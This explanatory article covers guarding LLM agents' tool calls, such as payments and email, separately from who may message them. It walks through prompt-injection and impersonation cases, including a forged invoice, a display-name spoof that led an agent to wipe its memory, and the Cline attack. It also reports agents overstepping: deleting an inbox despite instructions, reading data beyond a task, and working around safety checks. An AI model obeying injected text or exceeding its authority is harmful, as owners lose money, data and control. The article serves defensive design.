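# Guarding the tool calls of LLM agents that handle email and payments, separately from who may message them

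## What does permission to message an agent decide, and what does it leave open?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that can act on other systems, such as a mailbox or a bank account, as well as write text. Software called the harness runs the model in a loop. On each turn, the harness gives the model some text and a list of tools. The model replies with ordinary text or with a tool call, which is a structured request for a named action with given arguments, such as `send_email` with a recipient and a body. The harness, which holds the passwords and payment keys, carries out the call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again until the task is done. The model can act on the mailbox or bank account only through the harness.

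An inbound permission is a rule about whose messages may start or steer the agent, and the harness applies it before the model runs. A tool guard is a check outside the model that allows, refuses or holds each tool call before it takes effect. An operator can set strict inbound permissions without any tool guard, or the reverse. For example, a firm might let only two people message its agent but let the agent email anyone once either of them has written.

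Computer security has long distinguished authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which decides whether that party may have a particular thing done. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) points out that knowing where a request came from does not establish that the action is allowed. Permission to message an agent authenticates the sender and authorizes them only to put text in front of the model. Whether the firm should pay a certain sum into a certain account is a separate decision, which nobody can make until the model produces a tool call specifying both. The paper therefore places authorization at the tool call, including calls that only read data, since an agent that opens a private file has also used someone's authority.

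The difference between who may message an agent and what the agent may do matters so much because language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text written to make a model follow the text's instructions instead of its user's. The injection is indirect when it arrives in material the agent reads while doing a task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and an applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. Databases had a similar problem with user input that ran as commands, which programmers can prevent by sending the command and the data separately. David C argues that a language model has no such separation, because it takes in one run of text and predicts what comes next, and that the weakness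 may therefore never go away completely.

### A small firm's assistant

Suppose the owner of a small firm has given an assistant five tools. `read_inbox` returns the messages in the firm's mailbox, `send_email` sends mail from it, `pay_invoice` transfers a given amount to a given account, `delete_message` removes mail, and `run_code` runs programs on the firm's computer. The owner has also set an inbound permission so that the assistant takes instructions only from her and her accountant.

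The accountant forwards a supplier's invoice for €2,400 with a note asking the assistant to pay it. Someone who broke into the supplier's email has added a sentence to the invoice saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. The accountant has not noticed the addition. The harness confirms that the accountant is on the list of permitted senders and passes the message to the model. The model reads the note and the invoice together and requests `pay_invoice` with €2,400 and the new account number. If nothing checks that call, the money is sent to the new account.

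The inbound rule checked that the accountant sent the message and that he may instruct the assistant, and both were true. He authorized payment of this invoice to this supplier (the task scope), but the account number came from someone else, and an inbound rule does not check account numbers. Searching the message for signs of an attack would not help much either, because honest suppliers also change banks and write much the same sentence when they do. The payment can go wrong even if the model behaves normally, since a hurried clerk might have paid it too.

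### An inbound gate in practice

OpenClaw is an open-source framework that connects a model of the user's choice to messaging apps, memory and tools. Its settings show how permission to message an agent works in a real product. The operator chooses one of four policies for direct messages, which OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes as follows.

| Policy | Treatment of a direct message |
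|---|---|
| pairing (the default) | An unknown sender receives a code, and the agent ignores the sender until the operator approves it. Codes expire after an hour, and at most three requests can wait on a channel. |
| allowlist | The harness blocks unknown senders and offers no code. |
| open | Anyone can write to the agent. The operator must also add a wildcard to the list of senders, so that nobody opens the gate by accident. |
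| disabled | The harness ignores all direct messages. |

The harness applies the policy before it processes the message, so the model has no part in the decision and the message's wording cannot change it. Group chats have a list of permitted groups, and the operator can also limit which members may trigger the agent and require them to mention it by name.

OpenClaw's developers distinguish these settings, which they call trigger authorization, from context visibility, which covers what other text the model sees. By default, when an approved person replies in a thread, the harness also passes along any quoted message, the earlier thread and details of forwarded messages, whoever wrote them. The operator can restrict this material to approved senders, with or without an exception for one explicitly quoted reply. That helps in a busy group chat but does little about the forged invoice, because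 the accountant, an approved sender, attached it to his own message.

Operators can also mistake session settings for a limit on tools. A session is the running conversation given to the model. By default, OpenClaw puts direct messages from every channel into one main session, which suits a single person who moves between phone and laptop. Where several people can message the agent, the developers recommend a separate session for each sender on each channel, which keeps the owner's conversation out of the accountant's. Both conversations still run with the same five tools, and the identifier that selects a session only routes messages and grants no authority. Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares all of that agent's tool authority. The developers consider this fine among colleagues who trust each other and tell operators to run separate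 installations for people who do not.

The defaults for outgoing actions are much looser. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with the message tool can send messages across conversations and providers unless the operator restricts it. A request from the owner's private chat can therefore lead the agent to message someone else on a different app. Commands on the host computer also run without approval prompts in the default setup for a single trusted operator, which OpenClaw describes as an intentional convenience. So an operator can use the pairing policy to turn away every stranger and still have an agent that messages anyone and runs whatever code the model requests.

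These choices are documented, and the developers handle bug reports accordingly. They close a prompt injection report without action unless it also shows that someone got past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what the agent's code can reach). By that standard, the €2,400 payment would not count as a flaw in the gate, because the gate admitted an approved sender.

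Anthropic makes a similar division in Claude Tag, its assistant for the workplace chat service Slack. An administrator decides who in the workspace can use the assistant, and separately attaches credentials to channels or to the whole workspace. Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates* says that the text of replies from members the company has excluded never reaches the model, even in a thread that a permitted colleague started. This rule goes further than OpenClaw's default, but it still filters text by who posted it, so if a permitted colleague pastes in a customer's letter, the customer's words reach the model.

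### How an approved message leads to an unwanted call

An approved sender may pass on a stranger's text, as the accountant did, and stricter checks on the sender do not prevent this. For example, OpenClaw has a plug-in that watches a mailbox and starts an agent session for each allowed message. According to OpenClaw's *IMAP email trigger*, the harness compares the From address with a list and ignores display names and reply addresses. It then requires a pass under DMARC, a standard by which a receiving server can test whether a message really comes from the domain in its From line. It also rejects messages more than two days old. These are good checks, but the accountant's email would pass all of them. They prove that the accountant's domain sent the email, not who wrote the second page of the attachment.

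Strangers' text can also reach the agent while it works. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to go through the morning's mail and pay whatever is due. `read_inbox` then returns messages from everybody, including people the inbound rule would have refused, and their words reach the same model as the result of a tool call. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that even if only the owner can message the agent, any email, web page, document or pasted log it reads can carry hostile instructions. Surapani and colleagues trace the difficulty to the inbox being both something the agent needs permission to read and a source of text from people with no authority. How often models obey such text varies enormously from one model to another, but the inbound rule doesn't affect it.

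A sender may also be an impostor, or be genuine but ask for more than they are allowed to have. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty researchers tried to break a group of OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, Discord chat and unrestricted command-line access. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that one researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent noticed that the user ID was wrong and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the false identity. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted its memory and configuration files and accepted a new name and a new administrator.

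In that case the model itself inferred the sender's identity from a display name and a tone of voice. A rule in the harness that checked the permanent user ID would presumably have stopped the impersonation. Such a rule would not stop a thief who had taken over the accountant's real mailbox, because the address and domain would be correct.

A permitted sender who oversteps is harder to spot than an impostor, because the sender's identity is real. Suppose the accountant may submit invoices from known suppliers, but only the owner may approve a new payee or delete correspondence. Both are on the list of permitted senders, which doesn't record what each may ask for. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents they tested were poor at making such distinctions themselves. When people who did not own them asked two agents to run commands, list and transfer files, and disclose file contents, the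 agents complied with most requests that did not look harmful. A third agent, pressed with a story about an urgent deadline, handed over a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine, none of which concerned the person asking. The researchers had deliberately let anyone message the agents and had not restricted their tools, and they aimed to show that such failures happen, not to estimate how often. They used Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The setup is still relevant to the firm, because anyone who could message the agents could also try to use everything they had access to.

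Finally, the agent may get its task wrong without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her own inbox after weeks of trials on a test inbox. She had told it to ask before acting. Goldman (2026), reporting for *Fortune*, writes that it deleted the entire inbox regardless, and that Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempted deletion. It reports Yue as saying that the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, the step in which the harness shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limits. In both accounts, only the rightful owner gave instructions, so even a perfect rule about who may message the agent would have let them through.

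### The confused deputy

Computer scientists have known the pattern behind the forged invoice for decades. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler there and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its own system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files in that directory, where the billing records were also kept. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file named it as the file for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

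Each obvious fix had a problem. The compiler could have refused to write to any file in the system directory, but some users had good reason to write there. It could have refused the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one was added. Tymshare added a command that let a program declare which of two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy concluded that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to specify which one a given write relied on. He preferred a design based on capabilities, which are references that each identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer who had no capability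 for the billing file could not direct the output there.

The firm's assistant is in the same position as the compiler. The owner supplied the payment key and the forger supplied the account number, and the payment service makes the payment because the key is valid. The compiler's code could at least distinguish its two file names, because the statistics file's name was written into the program and the other came from the user. It only lacked a way to pass that distinction to the operating system. A language model, by contrast, receives the accountant's note and the forger's sentence as one stretch of text. David C calls the models "inherently confusable" for this reason, and concludes that engineers should limit what a confused model can do, since they cannot count on eliminating the confusion.

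He recommends a rule that came out of an exchange between two software developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The supplier has no right to spend the firm's money, so an assistant that has read the supplier's invoice should have none either. This rule would have saved the €2,400. It would also prevent the assistant from paying any invoice it had read, although the firm gave it `pay_invoice` for that purpose. A firm that wants invoices paid automatically needs a finer rule that lets the accountant's request authorize some of the call's arguments and prevents the invoice from influencing others.

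Writers on agents define a confused deputy differently, and the definition affects which remedy looks sufficient. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it narrowly, as an attack in which an agent uses its own permissions to reach a resource on behalf of a user who is not permitted to reach it. In the paper's example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent is allowed to read the personnel database, although the employee is not. Under this definition, the remedy is to run each request with the permissions of the person who made it. That would stop an accountant from getting something only the owner is allowed to order. It would not stop the forged invoice, because the accountant might be fully entitled to pay the supplier and the forger is not a user of the system. Surapani and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any case in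 which untrusted text gets an agent to act with a user's authority, which clearly includes the forged invoice.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building agents, and of a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All of them let a developer choose which tools or actions an agent has. (The paper calls this capability gating, where "capability" means an available tool and has little to do with Hardy's sense.) By default, none of them checks whether the values in a call, such as the amount or the destination account, are allowed. They may check that an account number has the right form, but a thief's account number would pass that check.

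To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and the toolkit carried it out against a mock payment system. The demonstration assumes that an attack on the model has succeeded and tests only what happens next. The audit covers specific versions of public code, and Mellafe Zuvic was proposing a guard to fill the gap. But the finding is easy to check in the code, and developers who know of it can add an approval step or a check of their own. If the firm's owner gives the assistant `pay_invoice`, that may amount to approving every payment the model later requests.

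### What the gate stops, and when it may be enough

An inbound gate is still worth having. Under the pairing policy, as OpenClaw's *Security and access control* explains, a stranger's direct message never reaches the model, so it cannot mislead the model. This prevents the easiest attack, which is to message the agent and ask, and it stops the attacker from trying different wordings and watching the replies. OpenClaw's developers write that most failures they see involve someone messaging the agent and the agent doing as asked. They give no figures, but this pattern explains why their advice puts identity first, limits on where the agent can act second, and the model's own judgment last.

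A gate also protects against persistence, which models handle badly. In another case described by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher with a real grievance against an agent pressed it for one concession after another, until it agreed to leave the chat server. The agent announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but each time it answered the next person who addressed it. It had no way to filter incoming messages, and Shapira and colleagues remark that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed without one. A gate that admitted only the owner would have blocked the researcher's messages and saved the owner the cost of running the model on them.

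Restricting who may message an agent may be all the protection some agents need. The clearest example is an assistant that only chats with trusted people about material they typed themselves. OpenClaw's developers consider even cheaper models acceptable there, although such models are easier to mislead. An agent that searches the firm's own price list and answers only the person who asked comes close to this. The restriction seems to be enough when no outsider's words reach the model and a mistaken tool call would do little harm. Even if only one person may message the agent, prompt injection is possible when outsiders' words reach the model, and an accident like Yue's is possible when the agent can delete a mailbox.

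The firm's assistant fails both conditions, since it reads the inbox and can pay, delete and run code. OpenClaw advises having a second, weaker agent read such mail. Its *Gmail PubSub triggers* recommends sending each incoming email to a reader that runs in a sandbox without access to the main agent's files and has only one tool, a harmless one for reporting its status. The operator then tests the reader by emailing it a harmless command and checking that it only summarizes the message. OpenClaw's developers point out that giving each email its own session would not be enough by itself, because the main agent would still have its tools in each new session.

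With a reader in place, a hostile email can no longer run code or send mail directly. But the invoices still have to be paid, so the reader has to pass its summary to the main agent, which can pay them. An accurate summary of the forged invoice includes the new account number. The main agent has reason to trust the reader, so it requests the same `pay_invoice` call as before.

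## How often do agents make calls that nobody authorized?

An agent may request an unauthorized `pay_invoice` call because an attacker's text steered it, or because it went beyond the user's request on its own. Published rates of unauthorized actions range from less than one in a thousand runs to more than half. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted and how strongly their tests encouraged unauthorized actions.

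### Agents that go beyond their instructions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, begin with the example of Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few promotional emails. Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure because Emily asked only for suggestions. A test that checked only for harm would pass the agent, since she lost nothing important.

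AuthorizationBench measures how often agents exceed their instructions, using 286 simulated tasks. Of these, 44 are based on real cases found in forums, social media, news reports, legal and policy documents and research papers. Each case was recorded with the user's instruction, the results that would count as finishing the task, and the specific actions that the instruction did not authorize. The other 242 tasks are variants of these cases, produced with language models, that change the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure.

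Every task contains something that pushes the agent toward a forbidden action. In 168 tasks the pressure is ordinary, such as a vague request, an outdated instruction in the agent's memory, or a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden one. In the other 118 the pressure is malicious. Some contain text that orders the forbidden action, and others contain a forged policy or approval that makes it look authorized.

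Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Another model searched the record of each run for the forbidden actions. A person judged 100 of the runs without seeing that model's verdicts and agreed with the model on 97.

Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on simulated services in a sandbox and deliberately left the forbidden actions possible. An agent that had permission only to read some files could also delete them. The results therefore show how often a model exceeds its permissions when there is no tool guard and the harness carries out every call the model makes, as the firm's harness does.

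The agents took a forbidden action in 1,315 runs, or 19.2%. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 at high effort, both in OpenAI's harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate also varied by harness, from about 14% in two of them to 19% in Anthropic's. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high), because GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell with it while Claude Sonnet 5's rose.

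In 19.1% of the runs that completed the task, the agent also took a forbidden action. The firm's owner would miss such actions if she checked only that the supplier received the money. She also couldn't conclude much from one successful trial. Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. Single runs finished the task without taking a forbidden action 75.7% of the time, but all three runs did so in only 63.6% of cases.

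Zhang and colleagues go further than their data allow when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one of them. They built every task from a known failure or a variant of one, and every task included some pressure to overstep, so a firm's everyday requests would probably go wrong less often. But the benchmark may also undercount violations. It counts only the forbidden actions listed in advance, and it would miss mistakes that develop over days because each run was limited to five minutes and 35 turns. The 19.2% is more useful for comparing agents and conditions than for predicting what will happen in one firm's mailbox.

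In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious injections. All four models overstepped more under ordinary pressure, and a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002). So even with a perfect filter for hostile text, the firm would still see a good deal of overstepping. Attackers could still be the greater danger, because the injections were fixed texts and a real attacker could keep rewording them until one worked. The 17.6% may also overstate how often the injections succeeded, since an agent might have taken some of those actions anyway.

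Higher stakes did not reliably make the agents more careful. In 91 pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would cause direct harm, such as a financial loss or a privacy breach, and in 20.8% when it would not. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

The agents could also ask a simulated user questions. This user replied only when asked and refused any forbidden action they proposed. Agents asked a question before finishing in 31.8% of runs. The overstepping rate was 14.0% in those runs and 21.6% in the rest, and the association held after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. Asking may not have caused the lower rate, since agents may ask more on tasks where the limits are easier to see. The simulated user was also always available and consistent, unlike a busy owner.

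The agents also often asked too late. They asked the user something in 313 of the runs in which they overstepped, but in 214 of those only after the first forbidden action. If the firm's assistant asks about a payment it has already made, the owner can at best try to get the money back.

### When extra access looks useful

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, studied a narrower version of the problem, in which nobody attacks the agent and it exceeds its authorization because more access would help. In their example, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact's details. One agent writes the email from those details, while another first searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. They call the second agent's behavior authorization drift.

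The researchers wrote 648 tasks, each with a permitted route that is enough to finish it and a more attractive route that breaks the rules. The temptation appears in the results of permitted tool calls. For the firm's assistant, it might be a remark in a supplier's record that the owner's private correspondence gives a fuller picture. Unlike an injection, the remark does not order the agent to do anything. The researchers tested 13 models over a total of 25,207 runs and counted a run as drift if it contained any tool call listed as forbidden for that task.

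The most capable models drifted most. These four results show the pattern.

| Model | Finished the task | Drifted | Finished without drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 81.3% | 25.0% | 62.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Llama 4 Maverick's 2.9% is not a reason to prefer it, because a model that gets little done has few chances to overstep. The same problem affects a setup Cao and colleagues tried, which separates planning from carrying out the steps. It cut one Qwen model's drift from 61% to 8%, but among the runs without drift, the share that finished the task fell from 94% to 23%.

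These rates are high partly because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took one of the forbidden shortcuts. They describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how common drift is in ordinary use. The models they tested are also behind today's best. Cao and colleagues argue that the drift was avoidable, because on 86% of the tasks they analyzed at least one run finished the job without it. But when a person inspected 20 of the tasks, the permitted route was feasible in only 14, which gives some reason to doubt that claim.

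Zhang and colleagues found no link between how many tasks a configuration finished and how often it overstepped, which seems to contradict the pattern in the table. The results probably differ because Cao and colleagues included much weaker models. Nearly all of Zhang and colleagues' configurations finished more than 80% of their tasks, and those that finished 93% to 97% overstepped at rates from 10.5% to 26.6%. A model apparently has to be fairly capable before it can overstep often, but capable models differ a lot in how often they do.

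In every model, the most common kind of drift was reading data that the task did not call for. This usually happened in the first half of a run, while work beyond the request tended to come later. The firm's assistant, for example, might search the owner's private correspondence before writing to a supplier. A guard that checked only `send_email` and `pay_invoice` would let the search through, which supports Surapani and colleagues' view that read-only calls need authorization too.

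### What happens in real use

Figures from real deployments are much scarcer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes findings from monitoring the company's internal use of the model. In rare cases the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored completions and were aimed at finishing the user's task.

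That figure is far below 19.2%, but the two measure different things. A completion is normally a single response from the model, while one benchmark run can contain dozens. Anthropic's figure also covers only the attempts to get around safeguards that its monitoring caught. An assistant that deleted a few promotional emails without being asked might not be counted.

For ordinary accidents, the public record consists mostly of single incidents, such as the deletion of Summer Yue's email. Krebs on Security (2026) reports from her posts that she ordered the agent to stop by instant message, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. An emergency stop should therefore not rely on the model reading a message.

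This one incident doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many mailboxes OpenClaw agents were handling without trouble at the time. It does show that the failure happens outside simulations, even to a specialist who had taken precautions. A similar accident at a small firm would probably never have reached the press.

### How often attacks succeed against current models

Laboratories publish system cards with new models and report in them how well the models resist prompt injection. For its September 2026 card, Anthropic used a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which holds public competitions in attacking agents. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from these competitions that had worked against several models, and ran them in 37 scenarios. The attacks are meant to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leak private data, destroy files or send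 money.

The card gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant of the other companies' models in the test, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the rest were between 24% and 53%, so the choice of model matters a great deal to a firm whose assistant reads strangers' email. Fable 5.1 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its successor in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

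Fable 5.1's results also depended on how the agent worked. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 4.1% of cases in which the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it called tools directly. The 0.0% result is the most relevant here because the firm's assistant mostly calls tools directly.

A 0.0% result does not show immunity. Across all settings, attackers succeeded in five of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.02% to 0.16%. The attacks were also not written for Fable 5.1. Anthropic notes that models targeted in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark because contestants tailor their attacks to them, so it leaves those models out of the comparison. A criminal who practised on Fable 5.1 would probably succeed more often than these figures suggest.

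Results for Claude Opus 5 show how much the choice of attacks matters. An earlier system card, cited in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, put attackers' success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark at 2.0% after 15 attempts. The September card puts it at 4.8% for the same model. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report in between, which is the most likely reason for the increase. The earlier card also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

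The test conditions differed between companies. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without the extra injection protections that Anthropic builds into its products. It apparently ran the other companies' models through their public services, which may or may not include such protections. The companies' own safety documents are also hard to compare. VentureBeat compared those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that they differed on many of the points a quick comparison would rely on.

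### Why a low rate matters for a busy mailbox

Suppose the firm's assistant reads 5,000 emails a month and one in 500, a rate invented for this example, contains an injection. That makes 10 hostile emails a month and 120 a year. If each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* hostile emails succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The formula assumes that the emails are independent, meaning that one email's failure doesn't change the next one's chance of success. The benchmark's success rates for a single attempt give the following results.

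| Hostile emails | At 0.07% each (Fable 5.1) | At 0.4% each (Opus 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (a month) | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| 120 (a year) | 8% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 98% |

The first row is close to the 0.7% and 3.6% that Gray Swan measured for ten attempts. For larger numbers of attempts, independence becomes a poor assumption. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. The formula predicts 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. Some scenarios presumably resist almost every attack, so trying again rarely helps there. The rates in the lower rows are therefore probably too high for an attacker who keeps sending similar emails, but they could be too low for one who learns from each failure.

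At a 0.07% success rate, a thousand hostile emails produce 0.7 successes on average, whether or not the outcomes are linked. If they are linked, the successes come in clusters. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that is vulnerable to it. If a thousand firms use the same model with the same harness, an email that works against one firm's assistant may well work against many of the others.

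A single firm's average loss depends on how much an attacker can take each time. At a success rate of 0.07%, 120 hostile emails a year lead to an average of 0.084 successful attacks. If each one costs €2,400, like the forged invoice, the average loss is about €200 a year, which many owners would accept in exchange for the work saved. If an attacker can get €50,000 in one payment, the average loss is about €4,200 a year. A more resistant model makes successful attacks rarer but doesn't limit the size of a payment.

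These rates concern instructions hidden in what the agent reads, and the forged invoice contained no such instructions. A model that ignored every injected command might still request the payment using the false bank details.

In a real attack in January, an injection against the AI coding assistant Cline helped an attacker reach thousands of computers, according to an account by the security firm grith.ai relayed by Krebs on Security. Cline's developers had set up an agent to sort bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it by filing one. The attacker filed a report whose title looked like a note about performance but also told the agent to install a particular software package. After exploiting several other weaknesses, the attacker got malicious code into an official Cline release, and thousands of systems ended up with a copy of OpenClaw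 that had full access to the machine and was installed without the owner's consent. In this case, a stricter inbound permission would have helped, since it could have kept a stranger from starting the agent.

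## Can instructions to the model do the guarding, or must the check sit outside it?

The owner of the small firm could try to prevent the forged payment by adding a line to the assistant's instructions, such as "Pay only accounts already in our records." This takes a minute, needs no new software and probably makes mistakes less likely. But the model can still request the payment despite this line, and the harness will then carry it out. A tool guard checks the request itself, after the model has made it.

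### The path of a tool call

With a guard in place, the €2,400 payment would go through these steps:

1. The model writes a request for `pay_invoice` with an amount and an account number. So far this is only text, and no money has moved.
2. The harness reads the request and checks that it names a real tool and that the arguments have the right form.
3. The guard compares the action, the account and the amount with the task scope. It allows the call, refuses it or holds it for a person.
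4. If the guard allows the call, it adds the payment key and sends the call to the payment service.
5. The payment service checks the key, applies any limits of its own and makes the payment.
6. The harness adds the result to the model's text and runs the model again.

`send_email` follows the same path, with the mailbox password in place of the payment key. The owner's instruction affects only step 1, where it changes which tool calls the model is likely to generate. At step 3 the guard compares values, so a persuasive sentence in the invoice does not affect the result.

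The harness also has to report refusals to the model. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents that the operator cannot modify, points out that without such a report an agent would continue as if the action had taken effect. The firm's assistant might then email the supplier that the money is on its way. An allowed call can also fail at the payment service or end without a clear answer. The guard in *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorization rules, still counts such a call against the agent's quota, since the action may have gone through.

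The owner should move the payment key from the harness to the guard and never expose it to the model. If the key appeared in the model's text or in a file that `run_code` can open, an injection could lead the model to email the key to a stranger or write a short program that pays the attacker directly. Without the key, such a program could still contact the payment service, but the service would reject its request.

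### Rules that exist only in the prompt

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how well models keep to a written list of permitted tools. The experiment used 507 tool descriptions for services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, each labelled with an area such as payments or analytics. In each of 200 tasks, an agent limited to one area had a reason to use a tool from another. Some tasks included an outright request for the forbidden action, and others only implied it. Some included a claim of high rank, and the rest began with a harmless request that led up to the forbidden action.

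Each model did the tasks under three conditions: with no rule, with a prompt that listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, and with a proxy between it and the tools. The proxy removed forbidden tools from the tool list before the model saw it, and also checked each call before passing it on. The table shows how often the model selected a forbidden tool.

| Model | No rule | List in the prompt | Proxy |
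|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The written list helped every model, but by very different amounts. Uppala's abstract gives 48–68% as the rate for models with explicit instructions, but the results show that this range is for models with no rule. Claims of rank worked best on Claude Haiku 4.5. When a supposed finance chief told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000, the agent selected Stripe's refund tool. On tasks of this kind, Haiku chose a forbidden tool 96% of the time with no rule and 22% with the list.

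These rates are probably too high for an agent that can decline, because Uppala required the models to select a tool every time. In a separate run, the models could also do nothing, and 100 of the requests were impossible to satisfy with permitted tools. With only the list in its prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of these cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. (The calls that Qwen and Llama made were not necessarily to forbidden tools.)

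The proxy's 0% follows from its design and would hold for any model, as long as the tools are labeled correctly and nobody steals the key that identifies agents. The proxy added about 1.5 milliseconds to a typical request for the tool list. The firm's owner could use such a proxy to remove `run_code` if the assistant never needs it. But the assistant does need `pay_invoice`, and Uppala's proxy checks which tool the model calls, not the account number.

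Keeping to a list is fairly simple. An agent may also have to decide which of two conflicting texts to obey. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested what happens when developers leave that decision to the model. The agents had a tool for deleting files and a memory containing an order to preserve them. Leong added a forged memory record that claimed authority and called for a cleanup. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, told the agent to consult its memory and did not forbid deletion. Leong tried 50 wordings of the forged record on 29 models, which gave 14,294 valid trials.

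The result depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Averaged over the models, 1.21% of trials contained a deletion call that named the protected folder, the only kind Leong had planned to count. But none of the 50 records named a folder, and the models that obeyed mostly chose the folder above the protected one. Deleting that folder would normally delete the protected one too, and counting such calls raises the average to 12.9%. Counting every deletion call gives 20.2%. The 12.9% measure is the closest to what an owner who wants the files kept would care about, although Leong chose it after seeing the data and the deletions were simulated. Without the forged record, the pooled rates were below 1% on all three measures.

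A stricter system prompt may help a great deal. In another test, Leong told 15 models that they had read-only access and must not delete anything. They requested a deletion in 132 of 7,500 trials (1.76%), and GPT-4.1-mini made 120 of those requests. This test also used different forged records and a different conversation layout, so the stricter prompt may not be the only reason for the low rate.

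Small changes to an instruction can also undo its effect. Leong tested two wordings of an instruction that told ten models to analyze the memory record before acting on it. Without the instruction, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1-mini both deleted in all 150 trials. Either wording stopped GPT-5.4 from deleting, but GPT-4.1-mini still deleted in 6 trials with one wording and in all 150 with the other. The wording that failed was longer and ended by telling the model to proceed with the user's request. An owner who added such a sentence to keep the assistant from stalling could remove the protection without knowing it.

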